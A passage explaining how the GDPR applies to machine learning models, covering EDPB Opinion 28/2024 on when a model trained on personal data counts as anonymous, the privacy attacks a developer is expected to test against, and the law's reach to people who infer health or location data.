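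The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this argument in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must judge each case by the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use.

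The Opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks a developer should test against. A small ε and a careful audit would be useful evidence for the clinic. Limits on copying would matter only if they also made these attacks harder. If the model isn't anonymous, the clinic needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, as it does for the photographs.

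The GDPR can also apply to the attacker. An insurer that infers that someone was a patient is processing that person's health data, which the law subjects to especially strict conditions. It can also cover a company that uses a chatbot to work out where a stranger lives, even if the model was never trained on anything the stranger wrote.
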